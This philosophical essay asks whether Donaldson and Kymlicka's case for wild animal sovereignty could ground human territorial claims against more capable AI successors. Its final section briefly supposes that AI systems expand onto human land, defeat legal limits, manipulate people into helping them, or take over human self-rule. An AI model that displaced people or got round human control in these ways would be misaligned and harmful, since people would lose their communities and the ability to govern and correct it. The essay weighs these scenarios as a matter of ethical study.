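# Wild animal sovereignty as a model for human territorial claims against more capable AI

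## What territorial sovereignty means and why AI raises the question

Territorial sovereignty is a community's recognised authority to run its own affairs on its territory without outside rule. States are the most familiar communities that have it. Until recently, few people asked what justifies it. Margaret Moore notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* that lawyers, political scientists and philosophers mostly assumed that a state comes with a territory.

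The justification for territorial sovereignty matters most when a community holds land that a stronger party wants. If the stronger party is also cleverer and could get far more out of the land, what right does the occupant have to keep it? European colonists faced this question in the Americas and generally answered it in their own favour. Humans also face it whenever they clear a forest where wild animals live. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, argue that wild animal communities hold sovereign rights over their habitats, which human settlers and developers must respect. If AI systems became much more capable than humans, humans would be the weaker occupants and might hope that the same reasoning protects them.

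"AI successors" are hypothetical future AIs, more capable than humans, that could replace humanity as the dominant users of land and resources. Informed forecasts made in 2026 of when AI might surpass humans generally differ by decades, with some before 2030 and others around the middle of the century. Surpassing humans would not by itself give an AI system the goal of acquiring land.

### Property, jurisdiction and sovereignty

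People often confuse three kinds of right over land, and all three can apply to the same plot. A house in Windsor, the Canadian city across the river from Detroit, is an example.

Whoever owns the house has property in it and in the ground beneath. Property is the right to use a thing, keep others off it and sell it. Philosophers usually treat it as a bundle of separate liberties, powers and claims, because different people can hold different parts. A tenant may live in the house, for example, while the landlord keeps the right to sell it. An American living in Detroit could buy the house without changing the border.

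Jurisdiction is the right to make and enforce law within an area, and the province of Ontario has it over the house. Canadian provinces have wide jurisdiction over education, health, roads and natural resources. But there are no border controls between provinces, so a community can govern a place without controlling who enters it.

Canada has sovereignty. It makes treaties, controls its outer border, and has a claim against other states interfering in how it governs. The University of Cambridge's (2008) introduction to a seminar by the political theorist Anna Stilz lists a state's territorial rights, which include jurisdiction over the people inside, control of public land and resources, taxation and regulation of private property, and control of borders. It also describes the puzzle Stilz wanted to solve, which is why Denmark has these rights over Denmark and not over Norway. Philosophers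 call this the particularity question. A community that shows it needs some territory may still have to show why it should have a particular one.

The difference between property and jurisdiction is easy to overlook when a legal system protects owners well. The philosopher Cara Nine distinguishes the two, according to a review of her book *Global Justice and Territory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Ownership concerns how someone uses, manages and sells things, while territorial rights include a higher-order power to change what property rights exist. An owner with no share in that power depends on whoever has it.

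In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the plaintiffs claimed land that the Piankeshaw and other Native American nations had sold in 1773 and 1775. The defendant held a later grant of land from the United States. Both sides agreed that the sellers had rightfully possessed what they sold, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs. It treated title to land as a matter for the law of the nation where the land lies, which by 1823 was the United States. A court foreign to the sellers therefore decided what legal effect their possession had.

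Property can also affect sovereignty. Jurkevics, in *Land Grabbing and the Perplexities of Territorial Sovereignty*, puts the land that investors and others grabbed in 2008–2010 alone at roughly 56 million hectares, with inhabitants dispossessed and displaced, and argues that private purchase can under certain conditions transfer sovereignty in effect. A rich enough buyer could therefore gain control of territory without an army. Jurkevics doubts that simply insisting on sovereignty is the remedy, however, since sovereign governments have often helped dispossess people and have kept them out of decisions about their own land. Sovereignty protects a community from outsiders but can leave its members exposed to their own rulers.

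Theorists disagree about whether property or jurisdiction comes first. Followers of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke start from individuals who own land and then agree to form a state, bringing their land with them. Most other theorists start from jurisdiction, because they think there are no settled rules of ownership until somebody has the authority to make them. The dispute matters for any weaker party. If property comes first, the weaker party can defend its land one owner at a time, but if jurisdiction comes first, giving up self-rule in return for a promise that its members may keep their houses means giving up the authority on which that promise depends.

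### A right to a particular place

A disagreement about whether anyone may keep others out of a territory at all underlies these legal categories. Donaldson and Kymlicka take their names for the two positions from the philosopher Avery Kolers.

Terrestrial cosmopolitanism is the view that everyone has an equal claim to the whole Earth, so no group may shut others out of a territory. A right to place is an individual or collective right to possess a particular place. Kolers adds that the holder need not currently be in that place, so people whom others have driven out can still have the right.

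On Donaldson and Kymlicka's account, terrestrial cosmopolitans and defenders of a right to place both accept duties of justice across borders, but differ over which interests deserve the most protection. Individuals have an interest in moving freely, while members of a community have an interest in governing themselves and keeping up their way of life somewhere, which they cannot do if anyone may come in and settle. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, a terrestrial cosmopolitan, ranks free movement higher, for animals as well as people. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that a right to roam the globe is no use to a Spanish hogfish on the Belize barrier reef, or to a swift fox adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan, because each needs its own kind of habitat protected.

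Immanuel Kant's "right to be somewhere" is weaker than either. Huber (2017), in *Cosmopolitanism for Earth dwellers*, reads it as a claim that arises simply because many embodied agents exist at once on the surface of one planet, whether or not anyone owns anything. The right is attractive because it needs few assumptions, but the fact that a being must be somewhere does not settle where. A government that forced a people onto a reservation could truthfully say it had left them somewhere to be.

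### Why a right not to be killed is not enough

Territorial sovereignty might seem unnecessary if a weaker party already has an inviolable right not to be killed, meaning a right that nobody may override for the greater good of others. The stronger party would then seem obliged to leave the weaker party in peace.

A developer can drain a marsh in winter, after the herons have left, without killing any of them. When the birds return in spring to a car park, they move on to another marsh, where other herons already live and food is limited. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka describes this pattern, in which humans take over the territory of wild animals and push them onto the territory of others, setting off chains of conflict and damaging the ecology they all depend on.

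Losing part of its territory can be enough to destroy a community. Flying squirrels keep warm by nesting together, so a group has to be large enough to survive the cold, and its habitat has to be large enough to feed that group. Donaldson and Kymlicka use the example to show that animals depend on territory in patterned and predictable ways. If loggers cut down part of the forest, the remaining trees may feed some squirrels but too few to survive the winter, even if the loggers never touch one.

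Humans are vulnerable in the same way. Rising seas may sink entire countries without any invader. Kolers (2012), in *Floating Provisos and Sinking Islands*, agrees with Nine that the peoples who lose their countries this way are entitled to territory as a remedy. Offering each islander a visa would save every life. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if people have a moral tie to a place, permission to move elsewhere cannot fully make up for losing their home and community.

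A defender of individual rights can answer that ruining a habitat harms the individuals in it, so a broad enough right against harm would cover the case. This reply has some force, since Donaldson and Kymlicka's own version of the universal right forbids harming animals for human benefit as well as killing them. But the harm often comes from many small acts that each do little to any particular individual, and a stronger party can always offer to make up for it with food, shelter or a new home. After enough such offers, the community might be gone even though every member is alive and well fed. A right to territory applies earlier, when the stronger party first proposes to take the land.

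### The better-use argument

One objection to any such right is the better-use argument, that whoever would make more valuable use of land may take it. Its classic source is the chapter on property in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that God gave the world to humans in common, but for "the use of the industrious and rational", and that a person comes to own land by working it. He thought that nearly all the value of land comes from that work, and he called land left to nature waste. He first estimated that a cultivated acre yields ten times as much as an equally fertile acre lying in common, then said the true ratio was nearer a hundred to one. He therefore thought that someone who encloses ten acres, and lives from them as well as from a hundred acres of wilderness, in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. His example of waste was America, where he doubted that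 a thousand acres yielded the inhabitants as much as ten acres did in Devonshire.

Locke put more limits on the argument than its later users did. He allowed people to enclose land only while enough equally good land was left for others. He forbade anyone to meddle with land that another person had already improved, so a better farmer had no right to evict a worse one. He also thought that states that had made treaties with one another had given up their claims to each other's land.

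These limits did not protect people who hunted and gathered. Locke counted their land as waste and still in common, partly because they had not joined the rest of mankind in using money. Whether the limits protected anyone therefore depended largely on what was called waste, and the people who wanted the land decided that. The same reasoning was used in court. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's account of *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, M'Intosh relied on Locke to argue that Native Americans had never owned the land and so could not have sold it. Kymlicka sees similar thinking in how humans now treat wild habitat as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one.

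The argument survives in milder forms. In *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights*, Kolers (2017) counts a "Lockean efficiency view" as one of two familiar answers to the question of who owns a territory, and finds that neither settles it. The philosopher Mathias Risse proposes that states may not turn migrants away from regions where people "under-use" the resources, meaning roughly that the population is small for what the resources are worth. Risse aims to help people in need, so it would be unfair to treat his proposal as a justification for conquest. But critics object that it favours intensive use and assumes that everyone values land as a stock of resources.

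If a hundredfold gain in output was a good reason to plough up a hunting ground in America, it would also be a good reason for a more capable AI to take Devonshire. Locke's own limits would block this, since people have already improved Devonshire, but "improved" is a comparative word. A being that could get a hundred times as much from the same acre might see a wheat field much as Locke saw the American woods. (A related argument, based on welfare instead of output, concerns what Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that would gain far more welfare than a human from the same resources.) Humans who want to resist AI successors on principle therefore cannot comfortably rely on the better-use argument anywhere else.

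### Arguing by transfer

The alternative is to find a principle that already protects some weaker party and show that it protects humans too. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue in this way when they move from colonised peoples to wild animals:

1. Colonised peoples had a right to their territory against stronger outsiders, because they met certain conditions.
2. Wild animal communities meet the same conditions.
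3. So wild animal communities have a right to their territory against stronger outsiders.

Donaldson and Kymlicka derive the conditions for sovereignty from its purpose. They argue that it protects a community's interest in maintaining its form of social life on a particular territory, against the standard threats of conquest, colonisation, displacement and alien rule. A community qualifies if it has that interest and faces those threats. It does not have to be as intelligent as the party that threatens it, so the argument might also apply to humans, with humanity in place of the animals and AI successors in place of the stronger outsiders. This extension is a reconstruction of where their reasoning might lead, which Donaldson and Kymlicka do not propose and may not agree with.

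One way an argument of this form can fail is that its principle may be false. If terrestrial cosmopolitans are right that nobody may claim a territory exclusively, humanity has no such claim. Defenders of the principle would object that the cosmopolitan view also weakens the natural explanation of why colonising the Americas was wrong.

The conditions may not hold for humans. Kymlicka concedes that they fail for some animals. He thinks frogs and other species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die almost at once, have only a weak principled claim to sovereignty, because their communities cannot care for most of their members. Humans meet this condition much better than frogs do. But they are less tied to a particular habitat than the hogfish, since people live in deserts, in cities and on the Arctic coast, and a critic could say that they need land but no particular piece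 of it.

Or the conclusion may be true but of no practical use. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider whether farmers and merchants have a right, on abstract principles, to expel hunters from their territory, because "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". The hunters may have had the better argument, but the judges who could have acted on it were part of the conqueror's government.

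## Donaldson and Kymlicka's case for wild animal sovereignty

Donaldson and Kymlicka set out their theory in *Zoopolis* (2011). Kymlicka, a philosopher at Queen's University in Ontario, was already known for his work on citizenship in multicultural states. He and Donaldson sort animals into the groups that political theorists use for people, which are citizens, foreign residents and foreign nations, and they class wild animals as foreign nations.

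Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that all sentient animals, meaning those that can feel pleasure and pain, have the same basic rights whichever group they belong to. Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, a critical review of their book, quotes the list: humans may not torture, experiment on, own, enslave, imprison or kill them. These rights are inviolable, so a surgeon may not kill a baboon even if its organs would save five people. Farming, hunting, zoos and animal experiments would have to end in their present form.

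Basic rights mostly restrict what humans may do. Canada may not torture a Japanese tourist or a Canadian, but it owes a vote and a pension only to the Canadian, because she belongs to the country. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that animals also have rights that depend on their relationship to human society, and that earlier animal rights theorists mostly overlooked these rights.

### Citizens, denizens and sovereigns

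Humans bred dogs, cows and chickens over many generations to live with people and depend on them. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that domesticated animals are already members of human society and should be citizens of it. A cow would have a claim to health care, protection from predators and a share of public space, and governments would have to count her interests as part of the common good. She can't understand political proposals, but some theorists of disability argue that people with intellectual disabilities can take part in politics through others who know them well and can interpret what they want. Donaldson and Kymlicka extend this idea to domesticated animals.

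Liminal animals, such as raccoons, pigeons and crows, live among humans without cooperating with them. Donaldson and Kymlicka call them denizens, a term for residents who are not citizens. Kymlicka compares them to migrant workers, and to religious groups like the Amish who prefer to keep their distance. Humans owe them secure residence and freedom from human violence, but not protection from everything else. In the GBS Schweiz interview, he says that protecting a sparrow in his back yard from hawks, owls and raccoons would mean putting her in some kind of cage, and he thinks the extra safety would not be worth the lost liberty.

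Wild animals avoid humans and live on their own territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans have roughly the same obligations to them as a country has to its neighbours. A country doesn't owe its neighbours pensions, but it may not annex them, pollute their rivers or send settlers across the border.

Grandjean doubts that the three groups are clear enough to carry so much moral weight. A moose can fall into a swimming pool, and it is hard to say whether ants are wild or liminal. Such cases make it hard to decide where wild territory ends, but they don't cast much doubt on clear cases, such as a fish on a remote reef.

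His deeper objection is that citizenship and international justice only make sense between beings who can, at least potentially, answer for what they do, and that animals cannot. He calls this their "irreducible innocence". If he is right, humans might still have strict duties towards wild animals, but the language of nations and borders would be out of place. Donaldson and Kymlicka's 2013 reply to critics suggests an answer, which is that animals need what sovereignty provides whether or not anyone can hold them responsible.

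### The argument from what sovereignty is for

In 2013 Cochrane and the philosopher Oscar Horta both asked which community was supposed to be sovereign. No species has a territory to itself. Lions and gazelles share the savanna, but it is odd to say that they govern it jointly when lions eat gazelles.

Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that the critics have asked their questions in the wrong order. The critics first look for natural communities and then ask whether these deserve sovereignty. Donaldson and Kymlicka first ask what sovereignty is for, and then who has to have it for that purpose to succeed. Their argument goes roughly like this:

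1. Rights protect important interests against standard threats.
2. Sovereignty protects the interest in keeping up a way of life on a territory against threats such as conquest and displacement.
3. Wild animals have this interest and face these threats.
4. The animals of a habitat all depend on that habitat, so they share an interest in keeping outsiders from taking or ruining it.
5. Sovereignty should therefore go to the animals of each habitat together.

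Donaldson and Kymlicka think the interest in step 3 is often stronger in animals than in people. A farmer from Saskatchewan could move to Belize and live well there, but a swift fox could not, and a hogfish could not survive in Saskatchewan.

Horta might deny that frogs, and other species whose young nearly all die soon after birth, have an interest in keeping up their way of life, since lives so short and painful may not be worth protecting. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that even if it would have been better for a tadpole never to have existed, a bulldozer that crushes it still harms it. This reply is plausible, but it defends the tadpole's interest in not being killed, which is narrower than an interest in keeping up a way of life.

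Step 4 relies on ecology. Vultures and hyenas eat carcasses that would otherwise spread disease throughout the region. Elephants and crocodiles clear vegetation, which opens paths and feeding grounds for other animals. A gazelle has good reason to avoid a lion, but both lose if a mining company drains the waterhole. Donaldson and Kymlicka add that human citizens also compete for business and sexual partners, and that some states contain ethnic or religious groups that barely tolerate one another. People generally don't treat these conflicts as a reason to deny that the states have territory.

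Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that habitats are not natural communities. They also deny that a habitat has rights of its own, since only the animals in it have interests. They treat the sovereign community as something people construct because it is useful, and point out that the same is often true of human states. Kymlicka says in the interview that one could equally describe each species as having its own sovereignty and pooling it with the others.

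Ecologists would help draw the borders, using watersheds, mountain ranges, coral reefs, and climate zones. The Belize barrier reef is a relatively easy case, because humans could designate the whole reef a sovereign animal zone and keep out fishing and pollution. Migrating wildebeest are a harder case, but they follow the same routes through the wet and dry seasons each year, so a border can account for those routes. Donaldson and Kymlicka also allow for mobility corridors and for partial or overlapping sovereignty.

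### What it would demand of humans

Sovereignty for wild animals would mean large changes in how humans live. Donaldson and Kymlicka's 2013 reply includes the following duties:

- **No further expansion.** Humans would stop building settlements and roads in wild animal territory, and stop extracting resources there. The human population could grow only as far as the areas already developed could sustain it.
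- **An end to spillover.** Humans would stop pollution and other harm from crossing into wild territory, including the effects of climate change.
- **Compensation and fair sharing of risk.** Humans would make up for the harm they cause, directly or indirectly. They would, for instance, run refuges for the many animals that human activity and infrastructure injure.
- **Redress for past injustice.** Humans would have to remedy historical wrongs as well as avoid new ones.
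- **Political representation.** Human institutions would include some way to speak for wild animals whenever a decision affects them.

Donaldson and Kymlicka regard all of these as duties of justice, so governments should enforce them by law rather than treat them as charity. The first duty only requires humans to live better on the land they already occupy, which leaves the border roughly where human expansion happened to stop. This arguably favors humans, since they did the expanding. The duty of redress might move the border back, but the 2013 reply does not specify how far.

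### Whether animals practise politics

The 2013 argument requires only that animals depend on a place that somebody else might take, not that they do anything political. In a footnote, Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish this protective purpose from an interest in self-determination, which means making one's own choices and taking one's own risks without human managers. They agree with Horta that self-determination is a better fit for social species that have few young and care for them than for other species.

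In *Animals and the Right to Politics*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2025) develop this part of the theory much further, arguing that animals are political agents with a right to govern themselves collectively. By politics they mean how members of a group make decisions together, distribute authority and settle conflicts. They think it is not enough for human politicians to consider animals' interests, because that leaves the animals no part in making decisions.

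Much of Donaldson and Kymlicka's evidence concerns monkeys. They report in *Political Animals*, an essay that summarises the book, that the twenty or so macaque species range from highly despotic to fairly egalitarian. Rhesus macaques normally live under strict hierarchies, but they become more peaceable if they grow up among the more tolerant stump-tailed macaques. Learning, and not just genes, seems to shape how a macaque group runs itself.

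They also rely on *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004), a study of a group of wild olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara called Forest Troop. In the early 1980s the troop's more aggressive males went each morning to fight a neighbouring troop for food at a tourist lodge's rubbish pit. Infected meat in the pit caused an outbreak of tuberculosis. Between 1983 and 1986 it killed every Forest Troop male that ate there, 46% of the troop's adult males, but no other members of the troop.

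By 1986 Forest Troop had become noticeably more peaceful. The researchers then stopped observing it, apart from a census, until 1993. By then every adult male from the years of the outbreak had gone, because males leave their birth troop at adolescence and join others. The males who replaced them behaved in the same relaxed way.

Sapolsky and Share recorded Forest Troop's behaviour from 1993 to 1996 and compared it with two controls, a troop about 50 km away and Forest Troop before the outbreak. Forest Troop's males fought about as often as the control males, but they fought rivals of similar rank instead of attacking the weakest males. They also attacked females less and spent more time grooming with them. Low-ranking males in Forest Troop had no sign of the raised stress hormones that the researchers had found in low-ranking males before the outbreak.

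The sex ratio alone probably doesn't explain the calm. The outbreak had more than doubled the number of females per male, but Sapolsky and Share looked at five published studies of other troops with at least two females to each male, and those troops resembled the controls.

The study supports the claim that a group of animals can have a way of life that its members pass on and could lose. If rangers broke up Forest Troop and moved every baboon somewhere safe, the troop's culture would probably disappear even if the baboons survived.

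Donaldson and Kymlicka claim more than the study showed. They write that the disease killed the troop's dominant males, but in the original data the males who died were more aggressive than the survivors and no higher in rank on average. They also say that the baboons, led by adult females, actively transmitted the new culture. Sapolsky and Share did find that females groomed newly arrived males much sooner than females in the control troops did. But the females were as friendly to aggressive newcomers as to others, which counts against their having taught the newcomers. The researchers thought it more likely that newcomers copied what they saw, or that baboons of both sexes relax when few males are aggressive.

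There is also only one such troop. Its culture spread to the new males during years when nobody was recording its behaviour, and the comparison of newcomers involved five males in Forest Troop and twelve in the controls. The commentary *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* says that how the males became peaceful is "hard to unravel with a single study". But according to the website Peaceful Societies, Sapolsky later wrote that the culture outlasted all the original baboons, which would extend the 2004 finding from the males to the whole troop.

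A learned culture is not obviously political. Donaldson and Kymlicka adopt the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that the first question of politics is how to secure order and peaceful cooperation, and they think many animal societies have answered it. In *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, Cochrane (2026) objects that animal communities contain too much routine violence to count as orderly. He also doubts that an animal that goes along with a group's norms is accepting anyone's authority, as Williams's account requires. Forest Troop bears on the first objection because it shows that the level of bullying in a species is not fixed. It does little to answer the doubt about authority, because a young male can pick up the troop's norms without any idea that the troop has a right to set them.

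Cavalieri, in *Politics with Animals*, accepts more than some other critics and has no doubt that animals engage in politics among themselves. She doubts that humans and farm animals can do politics together while industrial farms treat the animals as raw material. Her objection largely doesn't apply to wild animals, which don't need to share institutions with humans to run their own affairs.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also think that some animal communities govern themselves better than people do. They cite Margaret Moore's view that a community's right to govern itself depends on using its land sustainably, a condition that many animal societies meet and many human ones do not. This is awkward for anyone using the sovereignty model on behalf of humans, because humans' claim would depend partly on how they have treated the land.

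### Sharing a society and sharing a place

The attention to troops, herds and packs creates a problem for the older theory, which gives sovereignty to whole habitats. A baboon troop is a community in a way that a savanna is not. In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026) address this by distinguishing two kinds of political community, or polity.

A society-based polity consists of animals that live together under shared norms. It can be as small as a family of beavers or, for sperm whales, as large as twenty thousand individuals. African elephant societies have several layers, and a family that follows its own matriarch in the dry season may come under different leaders when it joins a larger clan. A place-based polity consists of everyone who lives in a region, whether or not they have much to do with each other, so it may include both wolves and waxwings even though they belong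 to different societies.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's main example is the Frontenac Arch, near their home in Kingston, Ontario. This spur of rocky land joins the Canadian Shield, the rugged country covering much of Canada's north, to the Adirondack Mountains in New York State. Moose and wolves travel along it, millions of migrating birds stop there, and many species will need it to move north as the climate warms. But it crosses the corridor between Windsor and Quebec City, where half of Canada's people live and a high-speed railway is planned. The wolf packs on the Arch can manage their internal affairs but can't do anything about a railway. Donaldson and Kymlicka want a polity for the whole region, with enough power to insist that the line does not cut the animals' route.

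No group in such a polity could keep the land for itself, and self-determination would not require exclusive control of territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw this idea partly from treaties among the Indigenous peoples of the Great Lakes. *Zoopolis* already allowed several sovereign communities to share a territory, but the idea now has a much larger role. It weakens the picture of a nation behind a border that made the original theory easy to grasp. Donaldson and Kymlicka still reject terrestrial cosmopolitanism.

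Borders remain important for the animals that live furthest from people. In *Political Animals*, Donaldson and Kymlicka say that humans should withdraw their territorial claims from many of the remaining remote areas, including alpine peaks, deserts, the Arctic, boreal forests and the ocean. They also say that humans should enlarge and connect these areas as restitution for continuing injustice. This goes further than the 2013 demand that humans stop expanding, because states would have to give up land they now claim.

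Relations across the new borders would resemble diplomacy between countries, or between members of a federation held together by treaties. Donaldson and Kymlicka see partial precedents in conservation law, including the New Zealand agreement under which the forest of Te Urewera owns itself.

Cochrane worries that restrictions on the use of wild land would fall hardest on rural, coastal and Indigenous communities, some of which live by hunting and fishing. Donaldson and Kymlicka take much of their inspiration from Indigenous traditions, but Cochrane points out that their limits on harming animals are far stricter than any Indigenous group has adopted. People who have themselves lost land to colonists could therefore bear much of the burden of ending the colonisation of animals, though this doesn't show that the limits are wrong.

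### Does a shared habitat justify sovereignty or only protection?

If Belize made its whole barrier reef a strict reserve, with no fishing, drilling or shipping, and enforced the rules well, the hogfish would keep its habitat without anyone recognising any animal as sovereign. If sovereignty is a tool for protecting ways of life, and a strict reserve protects them equally well, why insist on sovereignty?

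The 2013 reply does not really settle this. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare sovereignty with Cochrane's proposal, on which governments weigh the interests of animals against those of humans who want the land. They make a good case that animals would usually lose. But a strict reserve, like sovereignty, avoids this weighing, so a defender of sovereignty still has to explain what is wrong with a strict reserve.

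One reason to prefer sovereignty to a reserve is that the parliament that created the reserve can abolish it, for example if someone finds oil there. Humans who want the land would be judging their own case, and the history of colonial promises to Indigenous peoples gives little reason to trust them. This argument seems right, but it only shows that Belize should not have the final say over the reef. An international court or a very rigid constitution could take the decision away from parliament without giving the fish any authority.

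Donaldson and Kymlicka's case for giving the animals themselves authority depends on the interest in self-determination, which their footnote treats separately. The swift fox meets this test fairly well because it raises small litters and cares for them. The Spanish hogfish releases its eggs into open water and leaves them. So the hogfish, their standard example of an animal that needs a right to place, has a strong claim to protection but a weak claim to self-rule by their own test. Horta argues in *Zoopolis, Interventions and the State of Nature* that the problem is general, because most animals do not form the kind of political communities the theory describes.

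The newer evidence about animal politics helps with part of this by making self-rule more plausible for baboons, elephants and wolves. But that evidence concerns groups, and the territory belongs to the habitat's animals as a whole. Forest Troop may have had its own norms about whom to groom and whom to bully, but it did not govern the Masai Mara, and neither did the baboons, lions and wildebeest together. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that the members of a place-based polity may share little more than an interest in keeping threats out, which raises the question about the reef again.

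Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, proposes that wild animals should live in protectorates modelled on human protected states. He argues that calling them sovereign stretches the concept "beyond recognition" and hides how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming animals. His view is closer to Donaldson and Kymlicka's than this suggests, since they count protectorates and dependencies as forms of sovereignty. Needing protection does not by itself rule out sovereignty, since Iceland is a sovereign state even though it has no army and relies on its allies.

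But Iceland chose its allies and could leave them. If Canada wanted to run its railway across the Frontenac Arch and offered to build wide crossings for the moose and wolves, a human nation living there could accept, refuse or demand wider crossings. Wolves can't agree to a treaty, so either nobody may build there or some humans must decide on the wolves' behalf what a fair bargain would be. Donaldson and Kymlicka favour having humans represent the animals. The representatives could learn a lot by watching where the wolves go, but the wolves could not dismiss them for making a bad deal. Their job would be very close to that of a conscientious nature reserve warden.

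## Applying the sovereignty model to humans living with more capable AIs

If humans used Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument to defend their sovereignty against AI successors, they would be in the position of the wild animals. Human nations already have sovereignty, but people usually defend it by pointing to things that only humans do, such as passing laws and signing treaties, and AI successors might do these things better. Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that communities must earn sovereignty by learning to cooperate well enough, which makes their argument more useful to humans who expect AIs to surpass them.

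In what is probably its strongest form, the transferred argument is:

1. Human communities have ways of life that depend on particular territories.
2. Expansion by AI successors would threaten these ways of life through conquest, colonisation, displacement or alien rule.
3. A community that faces such threats has a claim to its territory, and the other party's superior abilities do not cancel that claim.
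4. AI successors would be able to understand such claims and act on them.
5. So AI successors would owe human communities what humans owe wild animal communities, including an end to expansion, control of spillover and compensation for harm.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but Donaldson and Kymlicka defend premise 1 directly. Kymlicka has also defended much of premise 3, though with animals in mind rather than AI. Legal scholarship on superintelligence partly supports premise 2, and premise 4 has very little support.

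### Territory and threat

Donaldson and Kymlicka say that the purpose of sovereignty applies equally to humans and wild animals, and they count the colonisation of the Americas among the gravest injustices that came from denying sovereignty to humans. People can usually move more easily than a hogfish, but their way of life can depend on a place even when they could live elsewhere. If a fishing village has to move to an inland city, the villagers may do well as plumbers and teachers, but they will lose the way of life they shared in the village.

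Humanity as a whole is a harder case because it has no single way of life. Danish farmers and Inuit hunters could each claim their own territory, and the argument would support thousands of separate claims. Donaldson and Kymlicka's answer about lions and gazelles may help, since it allows animals to share sovereignty over a habitat even when they conflict. North and South Korea have been hostile to each other for more than seventy years, but both would be worse off if machines covered the peninsula's farmland with solar panels. Human communities could therefore have a joint claim against AI successors without becoming a single community.

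*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, gives some support to premise 2. Licences, fines and liability only work if a state can make others obey. Chesterman argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that outstrips humans in almost every field, might predict and defeat any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into helping it. He asks whether the human legal order would remain sovereign.

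This is a reason to think that humans might be unable to stop AI successors from expanding, but not that AI successors would try. On that point, Chesterman refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a paperclip-making machine that devastates humanity without malice, because its designers specified its goal badly. The thought experiment shows that expansion is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Premise 2 is therefore best read as the conditional claim that if AI successors did expand, their expansion would be the kind of threat that sovereignty exists to prevent.

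Even AI successors that would never deliberately hurt a person could damage human communities with mines, cables and waste heat. Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* describes aliens with superior minds and technology who treat humans the way many vegans treat animals now, and concludes that humans would still be in serious trouble. A vegan doesn't eat cows, but she drives on roads, and her bread may come from wheat grown on former prairie.

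Alien rule is the least dramatic threat. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide well, until no human community really governs itself. It is unclear whether Donaldson and Kymlicka's list of threats covers rule that people invited.

### Why being outclassed would not cancel the claim

Kymlicka (2017), in *Human rights without human supremacism*, argues against the common view that humans have rights because they are more intelligent than animals, or because only humans can reason about right and wrong. He says that early defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, appealed to a hierarchy of species that separates humans from animals and ranks them higher. Later defenders dropped the hierarchy and appealed instead to conditions that humans share with animals, such as having a point of view and a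 body that others can hurt. But in the decade before he wrote, theorists he calls the new dignitarians had brought the hierarchy back. They base human rights on human dignity, which they think requires giving humans a higher status than animals.

Kymlicka calls this approach philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating. He prefers accounts that start from basic interests, such as security, subsistence and liberty, and from the standard threats to those interests. Institutions then have duties to avoid or prevent the threats. These accounts do not depend on how a right-holder compares with anyone else. Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument for sovereignty has the same structure.

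Chapter 2 of *Zoopolis* contains a related argument about inviolable rights, which Bailey (2013) sets out in a review also titled *Zoopolis*. The value of a life is separate from the rights of whoever is living it, so an old man has the same right as a young one not to be killed for his organs, even if the young man's death would be the greater loss. Presumably, a human would also have the right not to be killed to save an AI with a much richer life than any human's.

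The chapter also rejects the idea that rights belong only to persons, defined as beings who can argue rationally and follow principles they consciously understand. Babies and people with advanced dementia can't do this. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that basing rights on this ability would "render human rights insecure for everyone", since everybody lacks it at some point in life. They instead base rights on selfhood, which only requires that what happens to a being matters to that being.

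If humans may clear a gibbon's forest because they are cleverer than gibbons, it is hard to see why a much cleverer AI may not clear a human town. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2008) made a similar comparison when a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked whether zoos are ethical. He imagined creatures as far above humans intellectually as humans are above three-toed sloths. If it would be wrong for them to exploit us, he suggested, that at least raises the question of whether we may put sloths in zoos.

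A defender of dignity can reply that dignity might depend on reaching a threshold of ability rather than on ranking first. A woman who can reason, make promises and plan her life loses none of these abilities when someone cleverer arrives. On this view, humans and AI successors would both be above the threshold and gibbons below it, so humans could keep their rights without extending them to gibbons. This reply rescues much of the dignitarian position, and Kymlicka's argument is strongest against people who think that rights come from ranking above others.

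But someone has to decide where the threshold is, and so far the strongest party has always done it. Chesterman describes how the Nonhuman Rights Project asked American courts to recognise that two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, had a right not to be unlawfully detained. The judges accepted that chimpanzees are intelligent but refused, reasoning that rights presuppose duties in return. Critics pointed out that infants and people in comas have rights without having duties. AI successors might have duties to one another that no human could carry out, such as checking thousands of agreements every second, and an AI judge could use the reasoning in the chimpanzee cases to exclude humans. Excluding humans would be much harder if the threshold were as low as the ability to suffer.

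Kymlicka makes a similar point about politics in the 3:16 AM interview *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*. People have excluded animals from politics because they lack reason, language or moral self-control, and have at various times excluded women, the poor, racialised groups and people with cognitive disabilities for the same reasons. These exclusions were wrong partly because the claims about women and the poor were false. If AI successors said that humans could not follow the reasoning behind an energy policy, the claim might be true, so humans would need a defence that works even if it is.

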